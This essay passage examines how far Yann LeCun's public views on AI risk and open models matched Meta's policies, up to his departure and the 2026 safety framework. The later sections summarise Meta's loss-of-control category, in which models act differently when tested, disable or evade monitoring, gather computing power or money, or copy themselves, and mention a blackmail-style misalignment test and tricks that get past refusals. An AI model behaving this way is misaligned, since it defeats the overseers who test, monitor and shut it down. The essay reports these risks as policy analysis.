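The podcasts are weaker evidence of an official role. In May 2023, an interviewer on 20VC asked LeCun whether his job at Meta had ever stopped him from being impartial. He replied, "I say whatever I want", and added that the communications department did not tightly control him, according to machine-made notes on the episode. He contrasted this with Hinton's departure from Google. The booking may not have gone through Meta either, since the show thanked David Marcus, a former Meta executive who left in 2021, for helping to arrange it.

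But he answered a question about impartiality by talking about censorship. A company has little reason to silence a scientist who thinks its technology is safe, so his freedom to say so doesn't show whether he was biased. The comparison with Hinton has the same weakness, because LeCun's reassurances were convenient for a company that sold AI, while Hinton's warnings were awkward for one.

LeCun's freedom shows better where his opinions were inconvenient. Swisher read out posts in which he had called Donald Trump a threat to democracy and accused Elon Musk of buying a propaganda machine. Zuckerberg had recently dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. LeCun told her that he valued having an independent voice at Meta and that he wasn't "doing corporate speech, as you can tell". He also told her that LLMs were approaching a ceiling, in a year when Meta expected to spend $38 billion to $40 billion, much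 of it on computers to train and run them. (He defended the spending, on the grounds that hundreds of millions of people would use the resulting assistants.)

He could also be loyal to the company on subjects outside his field. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that the company described in the press was not the one its employees knew, and that "study after study" had failed to show that Facebook polarised people or harmed teenagers' view of themselves. His examples included an experiment in the former Yugoslavia in which people paid to stay off Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre became more polarised. He didn't mention a better-known experiment, published in 2020, in which economists at Stanford and New York University paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those people became less polarised on political issues and slightly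 happier. LeCun may not have known of it, although he was himself a professor at New York University. But he presented mixed research as if it all favoured his employer.

### Where he said "we" and where he said "I"

At the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked LeCun exactly what he was proposing when he recommended open source. According to the official record of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), LeCun said that governments should neither require openness nor regulate it "out of existence". He said that making the basic technology open was the way to make it safe, and that he was arguing for this "personally" and it was "also Meta's policy".

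That is a direct statement that he and the company agreed about open models. But he soon went beyond the testimony Meta had brought to the Senate, telling Ossoff that future AI systems would hold all human knowledge and that such a system "cannot be proprietary. It's too dangerous." Zuckerberg was less absolute. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made this irresponsible.

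LeCun also said "we" when he explained to Swisher why openness made business sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, so they have a reason to keep those models closed. Meta's AI tools are part of services that advertising pays for, so the company loses much less by giving a model away. "What we think", he said, is that an open platform improves faster, because outsiders try ideas that Meta's staff would not have thought of or had time for. By his figures, people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and made 85,000 public projects from it.

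This is a sensible commercial strategy, and LeCun was candid about it. He also acknowledged that Llama didn't meet the usual definition of open source, since Meta didn't release the training data or most of the training code. But he attributed the remaining limits on its use to "the legal landscape, essentially", which was only part of the reason. Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The law didn't require this clause, which had the obvious effect of keeping Meta's largest competitors from using the model freely.

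LeCun again said "we" when he described how Meta checked its models before release. Senator Martin Heinrich had asked whether any developer's safety team could really judge the risks of releasing a system. LeCun said "we" had vetted the people who could download the first Llama, to test what they would do with it. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data. A team independent of the designers had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and hackers at the DEF CON security conference had tried too. Meta then offered rewards to anyone who found further weaknesses.

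Meta's steps for Llama 2 were substantial, but LeCun's answer to Heinrich left out that the first model's weights had leaked onto a public message board about a week after its release. After that, Meta could not control who had them. In June, two senators had written to Zuckerberg about the leak. LeCun could have argued that the leak supported his case, because no disaster had followed. By leaving it out, he gave Heinrich the impression that the vetting had worked.

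On extinction, LeCun spoke for himself. He told Swisher that Hinton was "completely wrong" to think that today's LLMs have subjective experience, and said of Hinton's view on the existential threat, "I just think he's wrong". Asked when machines would become smarter than people, he began with "our" vision and corrected himself to "at least my personal vision". One of his ideas about openness was for data centres around the world to train a shared global model without handing over their local data. He said this was "not company policy".

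Fridman made the same division when he introduced LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. He credited "He and Meta AI" with promoting open models, but attributed the criticism of people who fear AI to LeCun alone. LeCun's pronouns are a rough guide, since he also uses "we" to mean scientists in general or humanity. But he was fairly consistent, and he deliberately drew the distinction in the exchange with Ossoff.

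### His statements beside Meta's acts

Clegg's public remarks came closest to LeCun's. On 19 July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2, he told BBC radio that current language models were in many ways "quite stupid". He said that many of the existential warnings were about systems that did not yet exist.

LeCun agreed with both points, but he makes a much stronger claim than Clegg did. Clegg argued that the danger had not arrived, while LeCun says it won't arrive even when machines are smarter than people. Someone could accept everything Clegg said and still think that governments should prepare for more capable systems.

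Two days later, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test new models before release and to give significant attention to certain dangers, including models that could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, break into computer systems, or copy themselves. Self-copying is among the loss-of-control scenarios that LeCun ridiculed.

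The commitments required little of Meta at the time. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, and Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4. A company can also promise to test for a danger without thinking it likely. In his written testimony, LeCun himself called the commitments "a critical step" and said Meta had joined because they reflected "an emerging industry-wide consensus".

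Six weeks after the hearing, LeCun sounded much less friendly to that consensus. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he had accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". Their companies had all made the July commitments alongside Meta. LeCun may have thought the commitments were reasonable and his rivals wanted something worse. Still, he was speaking for himself when he attacked these leaders' motives, whereas he had praised an agreement among their companies in his testimony for Meta.

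On the day of that report, 31 October, Mozilla published an open letter on AI safety and openness, and LeCun was among its first signatories. The letter conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Meta itself took up the cause in December, when it and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of firms and universities that promotes open AI.

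LeCun and Meta were furthest apart in May 2024, when Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below those thresholds. Two months earlier, LeCun had told Fridman that catastrophe scenarios rest on mostly false assumptions.

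| Date | LeCun | Meta | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | Calls the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" | Clegg says that current models are "quite stupid" and that many existential warnings concern systems that don't exist | On the present, yes; Clegg says less about the future |
| July 2023 | Tells the Senate in September that the White House commitments are "a critical step" | Promises at the White House to test for weapons, hacking and self-copying | In public, yes, but **Meta formally accepts risks he mocks elsewhere** |
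| September 2023 | Tells the Senate that he argues "personally" for open models | Has released Llama 2 with open weights | Yes |
| October to December 2023 | Accuses three rivals of fear-mongering; signs Mozilla's letter on openness | Keeps its July commitments, which those rivals' companies share; launches the AI Alliance | On openness, yes |
| March to May 2024 | Says that catastrophe scenarios rest on assumptions that are "mostly false" | Promises in Seoul to set limits on severe risks and stop if it can't meet them | No: **Meta formally accepts risks he mocks** |
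| Summer 2024 | Campaigns against California's SB 1047 | Writes to legislators against SB 1047 | Yes, for partly different reasons |
| December 2024 | Wants no restrictions on research and calls fears of AI-made bioweapons "incredibly inflated" | Remains committed to the Seoul promise | No |

Meta formally accepted that biological weapons were a risk without sharing the alarm of LeCun's opponents. Its technical paper on Llama 3, from July 2024, describes an experiment in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found that the model gave them no significant benefit. LeCun would have predicted that result, but Meta ran the experiment because the result might have been different. LeCun, by contrast, told Swisher five months later that people had distorted such dangers beyond sense.

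Meta and LeCun were back on the same side over SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of these models would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then caused a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill. LeCun warned that regulating research and development would have "apocalyptic consequences", and Swisher told him that he had lobbied against the bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to legislators on the company's behalf that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger open models.

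LeCun usually argues that governments may regulate products but not research. He made this distinction on 20VC in 2023 and again with Swisher, when he said the number of acceptable restrictions on research was "none". The distinction applies reasonably well to SB 1047, because some of the bill's duties began before a developer started to train a model. The bill also posed a problem for open weights, because developers can't supervise them after release.

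But the bill had a good deal in common with what Meta had just promised in Seoul. Under both, developers would write down how they would handle severe risks and hold a model back if they couldn't control them. Meta was willing to make that promise but not to let a court enforce it. LeCun opposed the bill because he thought the catastrophe it described was imaginary. Since both objections led to opposing the bill, a legislator who heard only that conclusion could easily have taken them for one position.

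Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with LeCun that a threshold based on model size was a poor test, but for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

LeCun used the argument about thresholds against two other sets of rules. He told Swisher that he had signed a letter to President Biden because Biden's executive order on AI, like the European Union's AI Act, would make developers "get a license from the government" above a certain amount of computation. Neither required a license. The executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra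 duties.

By Meta's figures, its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the European limit and less than half of the American one. LeCun complained that a limit on computation "makes absolutely no sense." He may be right, because the same amount of computation produces better models every year, but he was also objecting to a rule that applied to his employer's best product.

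### Conviction or company interest

LeCun held his main opinions more than three years before Meta released the first Llama, the product they later helped protect. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with false information. LeCun told Swisher that he had made fun of this decision because the system wasn't nearly capable enough to justify the secrecy. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By the end of 2019, LeCun had also published his argument that machines would have no urge to dominate and defended it against Russell on Facebook.

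So he can't have invented these arguments to defend Llama. Facebook could still have influenced his views more generally, because by 2019 he had worked there for five years, and the company gained from sharing software long before it had a language model to share. The best example is PyTorch, which began there and which nearly the whole industry now uses to build neural networks. But he had demanded openness before he joined, and he told Swisher that he had learned how to do ambitious research in industry decades earlier, at Bell Labs. The simplest explanation is that he joined a company whose interests suited his convictions and stayed because they still did.

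In 2023 LeCun began making the case more often and more angrily. Someone who suspects a commercial motive could point out that Meta had just begun to release Llama and needed favorable regulation. The timing also fits another explanation, because ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the first Llama and the pause letter came a month after it. Even a scientist with no employer might have become louder that spring if he thought his colleagues were frightening the public for no reason.

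The subjects on which LeCun's opinions conflicted with Meta's interests show more clearly how far he spoke for the company. He said that LLMs were reaching a ceiling while Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on them, and he insulted an incoming president whom its chief executive was courting. A spokesman would not have done either. On extinction, a spokesman would have said what Clegg said, which was reassuring about current products and left Meta free to sign whatever governments proposed. LeCun's position was more extreme than Meta needed and fit poorly with the company's promises in Seoul.

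Commercial interest explains Meta's behaviour better than LeCun's. Meta sent him to the Senate to argue for openness, and his prize and professorship made the company's case more persuasive. It had no reason to stop him from arguing against extinction risk, because listeners who believed him would be less likely to support rules like SB 1047. He told Swisher that he talked to many governments about AI, though he had no influence on Meta's relations with them. A minister who heard a vice president of Meta argue for open models could reasonably have thought he was speaking for the company.

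Meta's interests matter when LeCun asks people to take his word for something that Meta was in the best position to know. He told Swisher that "we haven't been aware of anything really bad" done with the company's models in almost two years. But Meta can't see what people do with model weights on their own computers, and it would have had good reason not to look very hard. Its interests don't affect his arguments about whether orangutans want to rule each other or whether errors accumulate in a long answer, because anyone can check those.

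## Meta's change of course and LeCun's departure, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Meta started to back away from the view of open models it had shared with LeCun, and he left at the end of the year. The break helps show whose views he had been giving on podcasts. While he and Meta agreed, a listener couldn't tell whether he was repeating the company's line or giving his own view, which the company happened to share. Once Meta changed direction, a spokesman would have changed his position too or kept quiet.

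### What Meta promised in February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, to keep the promise it had made in Seoul the previous May. The framework covers the most advanced models Meta expected to build. It starts from the disasters Meta wants to prevent and works back to what a model would have to do to cause them.

Meta named six such disasters. Three involve hacking or fraud:

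- an automated break-in at a large company with excellent security
- automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- widespread economic damage from scams run by AI from start to finish

The other three involve weapons:

- people with little or moderate skill getting hold of known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact
- skilled groups getting hold of high-impact biological weapons
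- groups with extensive resources developing biological weapons with new capabilities

Meta excluded any disaster that people could already cause with existing tools. LeCun had accepted much the same test from Fridman when they discussed what an LLM adds beyond a search engine. Meta also counted a disaster only if there was a plausible way it could happen and the harm would be large in scale and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

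The framework sorts models into three levels of risk. A model is critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, meaning that the scenario wouldn't happen without that model, and if Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta promised to stop developing such a model. A model is high risk if it would significantly help with a scenario without making the whole scenario possible, and Meta promised not to release it until it had reduced the risk. Meta could release models of moderate risk.

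The word "uniquely" weakens the promise a good deal. If an attacker could use either of two companies' models equally well, neither model is essential, so on a literal reading neither company would have to stop. Meta could also move a critical model down a level by finding another obstacle between the attacker and the disaster, adding it to the framework and testing again. Meta thought the science of testing was too immature for numerical limits, so it set none and left senior managers to decide what counted as significant help.

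Even so, the framework contradicted LeCun's public statements. Two months earlier he had rejected any restrictions on research and dismissed fears of AI-made biological weapons. Meta now listed three kinds of weapons disaster and said it might halt development to prevent them. In the framework's scenario about unknown software flaws, attackers get ahead of defenders, which LeCun had told Fridman wouldn't happen. Meta may have considered these events unlikely, but companies don't usually promise to abandon expensive products over dangers they think are imaginary.

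LeCun and Meta remained much closer on the risk of a machine takeover. None of the six disasters involves AI acting against people on its own initiative. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than "a wide range of theoretical risks", which resembles what Clegg had said in 2023. It mentioned deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable.

Meta also said it intended to keep releasing models openly. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* mentioned the framework's warnings alongside Zuckerberg's wish to make artificial general intelligence available to everyone. So in February 2025 Meta still agreed with LeCun that openness should be the normal policy, but it had put in writing when it would make exceptions.

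### A laboratory for superintelligence

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed, and Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work. In June he hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Scale AI mainly supplied other companies with human-labelled data for training models. Wang took charge of a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, and Meta placed LeCun under him, according to the AFP report in Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025).

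Meta was now spending most heavily on an approach that LeCun, its chief AI scientist, publicly called a dead end. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new unit. LeCun kept his title and his research at FAIR, but Zhao was now the senior scientist on the project that mattered most to the company.

On 30 July Zuckerberg set out the unit's purpose in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that this improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought its uses would probably be settled by the end of the decade. Earlier that month LeCun had said that even a good path to human-level AI was at least five years away.

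Near the end of the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but that it would raise "novel safety concerns", so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that such AI might soon be too powerful to leave open to the world. The letter is vaguer, naming no model that Meta would hold back and no danger that would lead it to do so. Zuckerberg had expressed much the same reservation in 2024.

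LeCun had rejected this reasoning in his third interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that keeping AI closed for security reasons would lead to "a very bad future" in which a few companies controlled everyone's information. He considered this a worse danger than the risks Zuckerberg saw in openness, and he regarded openness as the main protection against it.

The letter still includes some of what LeCun wanted. Zuckerberg criticised companies that would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, and wanted everyone to have a personal version. He expected people to use it through glasses that see and hear what they do, much as LeCun had described to Fridman. But he planned to deliver these assistants to billions of people through Meta's own products. If Meta also kept the weights private, its users would depend on one company's assistant, which LeCun had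 warned about.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The cuts included some jobs at FAIR but spared TBD Lab, the group Wang had set up to build Meta's most advanced models. LeCun had argued for years that human-level AI still needed ideas nobody had found, and he had founded FAIR to look for them.

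### Who gave which reasons for his leaving

*The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta within months to start a company. LeCun confirmed this on 19 November in posts on Facebook and LinkedIn and in a memo to staff. He would stay until the end of the year.

LeCun presented his departure as amicable. He wrote on Facebook that he was starting a company to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence programme he had pursued for several years. He said in the LinkedIn post that the technology would have uses in many industries, some outside Meta's business, and that an independent company could reach them, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He thanked Zuckerberg and three other present and former executives for their support, and called the creation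 of FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement.

This reason is believable, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising on social networks and has little use for software that controls a chemical plant. But LeCun also had reason to be polite, because he wanted Meta as a partner. According to The Edge Singapore, he wrote in the memo that Meta would have access to the new company's innovations. Meta became a partner but not an investor.

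A person familiar with Meta's plans said that Meta intended to work with LeCun's company and was still settling the details, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). That person gave no reason for LeCun's departure.

The less friendly explanations came from Bloomberg's reporting and from unnamed insiders, and The Decoder collected several of them:

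- LeCun had struggled to get money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on new projects and prominent hires.
- The creation of the superintelligence unit had reduced his influence, and he had considered leaving by the middle of 2025.
- Meta had tightened its control over what researchers could publish, and people at FAIR saw this as a limit on their academic freedom.
- He and Zuckerberg disagreed about the Trump administration.

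The public record confirms some of this, including the new reporting line and the cuts at FAIR. Tech World BD's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to quit, plans AMI startup* (2025) noted that the announcement followed weeks of restructuring. LeCun had also criticized Trump publicly, but he had been doing so for at least a year without leaving.

If accurate, the claim about publications would be the most serious, because it would mean Meta had weakened the freedom to publish that LeCun had made a condition of joining. However, the claim rests on how FAIR's researchers saw the new rules, and a review before publication can be anything from a formality to a ban.

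Reports of his departure also repeated an old mistake about his job. AFP wrote that he had led FAIR for 12 years, but by his own count in the LinkedIn post, he had directed it for five years and then spent seven as chief AI scientist. Readers who thought he ran Meta's AI research until 2025 would have found it natural to treat his opinions as the company's.

### What he said once he was free to say it

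LeCun still held his title at Meta when The Information Bottleneck published its interview with him on 15 December 2025. In it, he described what he took to be the industry's plan for superintelligence, which was to train LLMs on more synthetic data, "hire thousands of people to school your system in post-training", and think up new adjustments to reinforcement learning. He said it would never work. He named no company in that passage, but the second step closely resembles what Scale AI sold, and Scale AI's former chief executive by then ran the unit LeCun belonged to.

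LeCun was more specific in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, in which he called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" but also said that Wang learned fast, according to The Decoder. The hiring deal had technically made Wang his boss, but LeCun told the newspaper, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also suggested that some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying publicly that LLMs were a dead end.

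That last remark supports what LeCun had told the 20VC podcast in 2023, that he said whatever he wanted. If he was right about his colleagues, his views on LLMs were by then an embarrassment to the company, and he kept expressing them. But he was describing his own courage, and he didn't claim that anyone had ordered him to be quiet.

LeCun admitted that Meta's published test results for Llama 4 had been "fudged a little bit". The team had used different versions of the model for different tests, which made the results look better than any one version deserved. The Decoder reported LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Outsiders had noticed the problem almost at once in April 2025, but LeCun gave his blunt account nine months later, after he had left Meta. While he worked there, he seems to have been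 freer to discuss science than his colleagues' conduct, as most employees would be.

LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM project since the first Llama. By that account, he had hardly worked on Llama 2, so when he testified to the Senate about what "we" had done to make it safe, he was presumably passing on what colleagues had told him. He did take part in the meetings about whether to release Llama 2 openly, so he could speak from experience about why Meta favoured openness, but he was closer to a spokesman on how well the company had tested the model.

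### AMI Labs and a new set of interests

Smith (2025) reported on 19 December that LeCun was already in talks with investors who would value his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at about $3.5 billion. The company raised $1.03 billion the following March. LeCun became executive chairman, the title he gives in his published conversation with James Manyika, and chose Alexandre LeBrun, the co-founder of the medical AI company Nabla, as chief executive. The arrangement resembles LeCun's later years at Meta, when he set the direction of research and other people managed it.

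LeCun based AMI Labs' business plan on his case against LLMs. The company aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, the four abilities he says LLMs lack.

LeCun's departure from Meta replaced one commercial interest with another, so his motives in 2026 deserve about as much scrutiny as they did in 2023. As a vice president of Meta, he worked for a company that gained from light regulation of open models. He is now chairman of AMI Labs and needs investors to believe that LLMs will stall and that his own design will be safer.

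Yet LeCun said much the same things about risk as before. Part of the title of Unsupervised Learning's May 2026 episode with him was "Why Hinton is Wrong", a claim he had been making for three years. He was still warning about rules against open models at the UN's Open Source Week, months after leaving Meta and about a year after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced.

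LeCun treated the summer's incidents as faults that engineers could repair, and in Seoul he recommended better architecture only alongside ordinary safety engineering. He could have promoted AMI Labs more strongly by citing the incidents as proof that LLMs were dangerous and that the company's controllable systems were the solution.

He was just as dismissive about calls to slow down. Dario Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed it. Four days later, at Sciences Po, LeCun questioned whether LLMs could endanger humanity at all, given how limited they are. If he had wanted to frighten customers away from his rivals, he would have argued that LLMs were dangerous. He may have had another commercial motive, since a general slowdown or strict new rules would also have restricted AMI Labs, but the simpler explanation is that he believed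 what he had been saying since 2019.

His argument did change in one respect. In 2024 he mostly told Fridman that LLMs were not on the way to human-level AI, and he relied on gradual progress and guardrails to make later systems safe. By September 2026 he used the limits of LLMs as evidence that they were harmless on the largest scale. He made this stronger claim after a year in which LLM agents had become much more capable. It is also harder to defend given his earlier complaint that LLMs are uncontrollable, because the only protection left is their weakness and the safeguards people build around them.

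### Meta's safety policy after LeCun

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version changed the standards for judging a model dangerous and Meta's promises about what would follow such a judgment.

| Risk level | What put a model there in 2025 | Meta's measure in 2025 | What puts a model there in 2026 | Meta's measure in 2026 |
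|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | It gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable one | Do not release | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
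| Moderate or lower | It gives no significant help | Release | It couldn't substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

Meta made it easier for a model to count as dangerous. A model can "substantially contribute" to an attack even if the attackers could have used another one, so the loophole created by "uniquely" is now much smaller. But Meta also removed the plain instructions to stop and not to release.

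The second change may matter less than the new labels make it seem. In 2025 Meta already allowed itself to continue with a model once it had reduced the risk. In 2026 it still says it will develop a critical model further only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But some of its examples of an acceptable result are lenient. On one test of questions that could help someone make biological weapons, a model may pass if it refuses or answers safely 80% of the time, and 40% of the time when people use typical tricks to get around its safeguards.

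Meta departed furthest from LeCun by adding loss of control as a third category of catastrophe, alongside hacking and weapons such as biological ones. LeCun had spent years calling the fear of losing control of AI ridiculous. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a large effect on the world, and can't realistically regain it.

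Meta named two ways control might fail. In the first, developers can no longer judge a model's safety before they deploy it, because AI is speeding up research faster than they can run tests, or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it's being tested. In the second, they can no longer monitor the model in use, because it disables the monitoring software or learns to evade it. Meta examines a model more closely once it can consistently complete software tasks that take a skilled person two hours or more. Leading models from other companies had probably passed that mark by spring 2026, judging by METR's measurements.

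Meta also described dangers that it couldn't yet measure well. One was that AIs might gather computing power or money "as an instrumental means to accomplish their objectives more effectively", perhaps by copying themselves. This is nearly the same as Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which LeCun had said mattered only in a fantasy world.

Meta promised to publish a description of how it wants each advanced model to behave, which would include accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. LeCun could fairly call these the brakes that he always said engineers would fit. Meta also plans to test whether its models behave as described. Its example of an acceptable result, which it says it may revise, is a score of at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If this is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and if the score counts harmful behaviour, that is a low standard,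 because a model that misbehaved in half of its runs would pass.

The new framework also applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, even if it isn't unusually capable. SB 1047, the California bill that LeCun had campaigned against, used the same threshold.

Meta may have written its new framework partly to comply with the law, so the document alone doesn't show that the company adopted the views of LeCun's opponents after he left. California had passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and uses the threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts a model escaping its developer's control as one of those risks and protects employees who report dangers, as Meta's new framework does. Meta's lawyers may have had as much influence on the document as its scientists. Still, a company that agreed with LeCun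 could have met the law's requirements without writing several pages on how a model might deceive the people watching it.

Meta kept a weaker commitment to openness. In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". The matching passage in the 2026 version omits this and mentions sharing weights only where the framework's procedures allow it. If Meta might publish a model's weights, it says it will first train the model further in dangerous subjects to find out how much harm someone else could do with it. This test takes into account the objection that anyone with the weights can remove the guardrails.

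Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang, appeared the day after the new framework, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). In August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta still released some models openly and opposed rules that would make this harder, but it now decided case by case which models to release, as Zuckerberg had said it would in his 2025 letter.

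On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's call for a slower pace, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). LeCun had mocked OpenAI in 2019 for holding back GPT-2 on similar grounds. As with SB 1047, he and his former employer were on the same side of a policy question for different reasons. Zuckerberg argued that companies could manage the danger themselves, while LeCun, speaking in Paris the next day, doubted that LLMs posed a danger to humanity. LeCun's view would allow a delay over hacking or fraud, but not over the category of risk that Meta had added in April.
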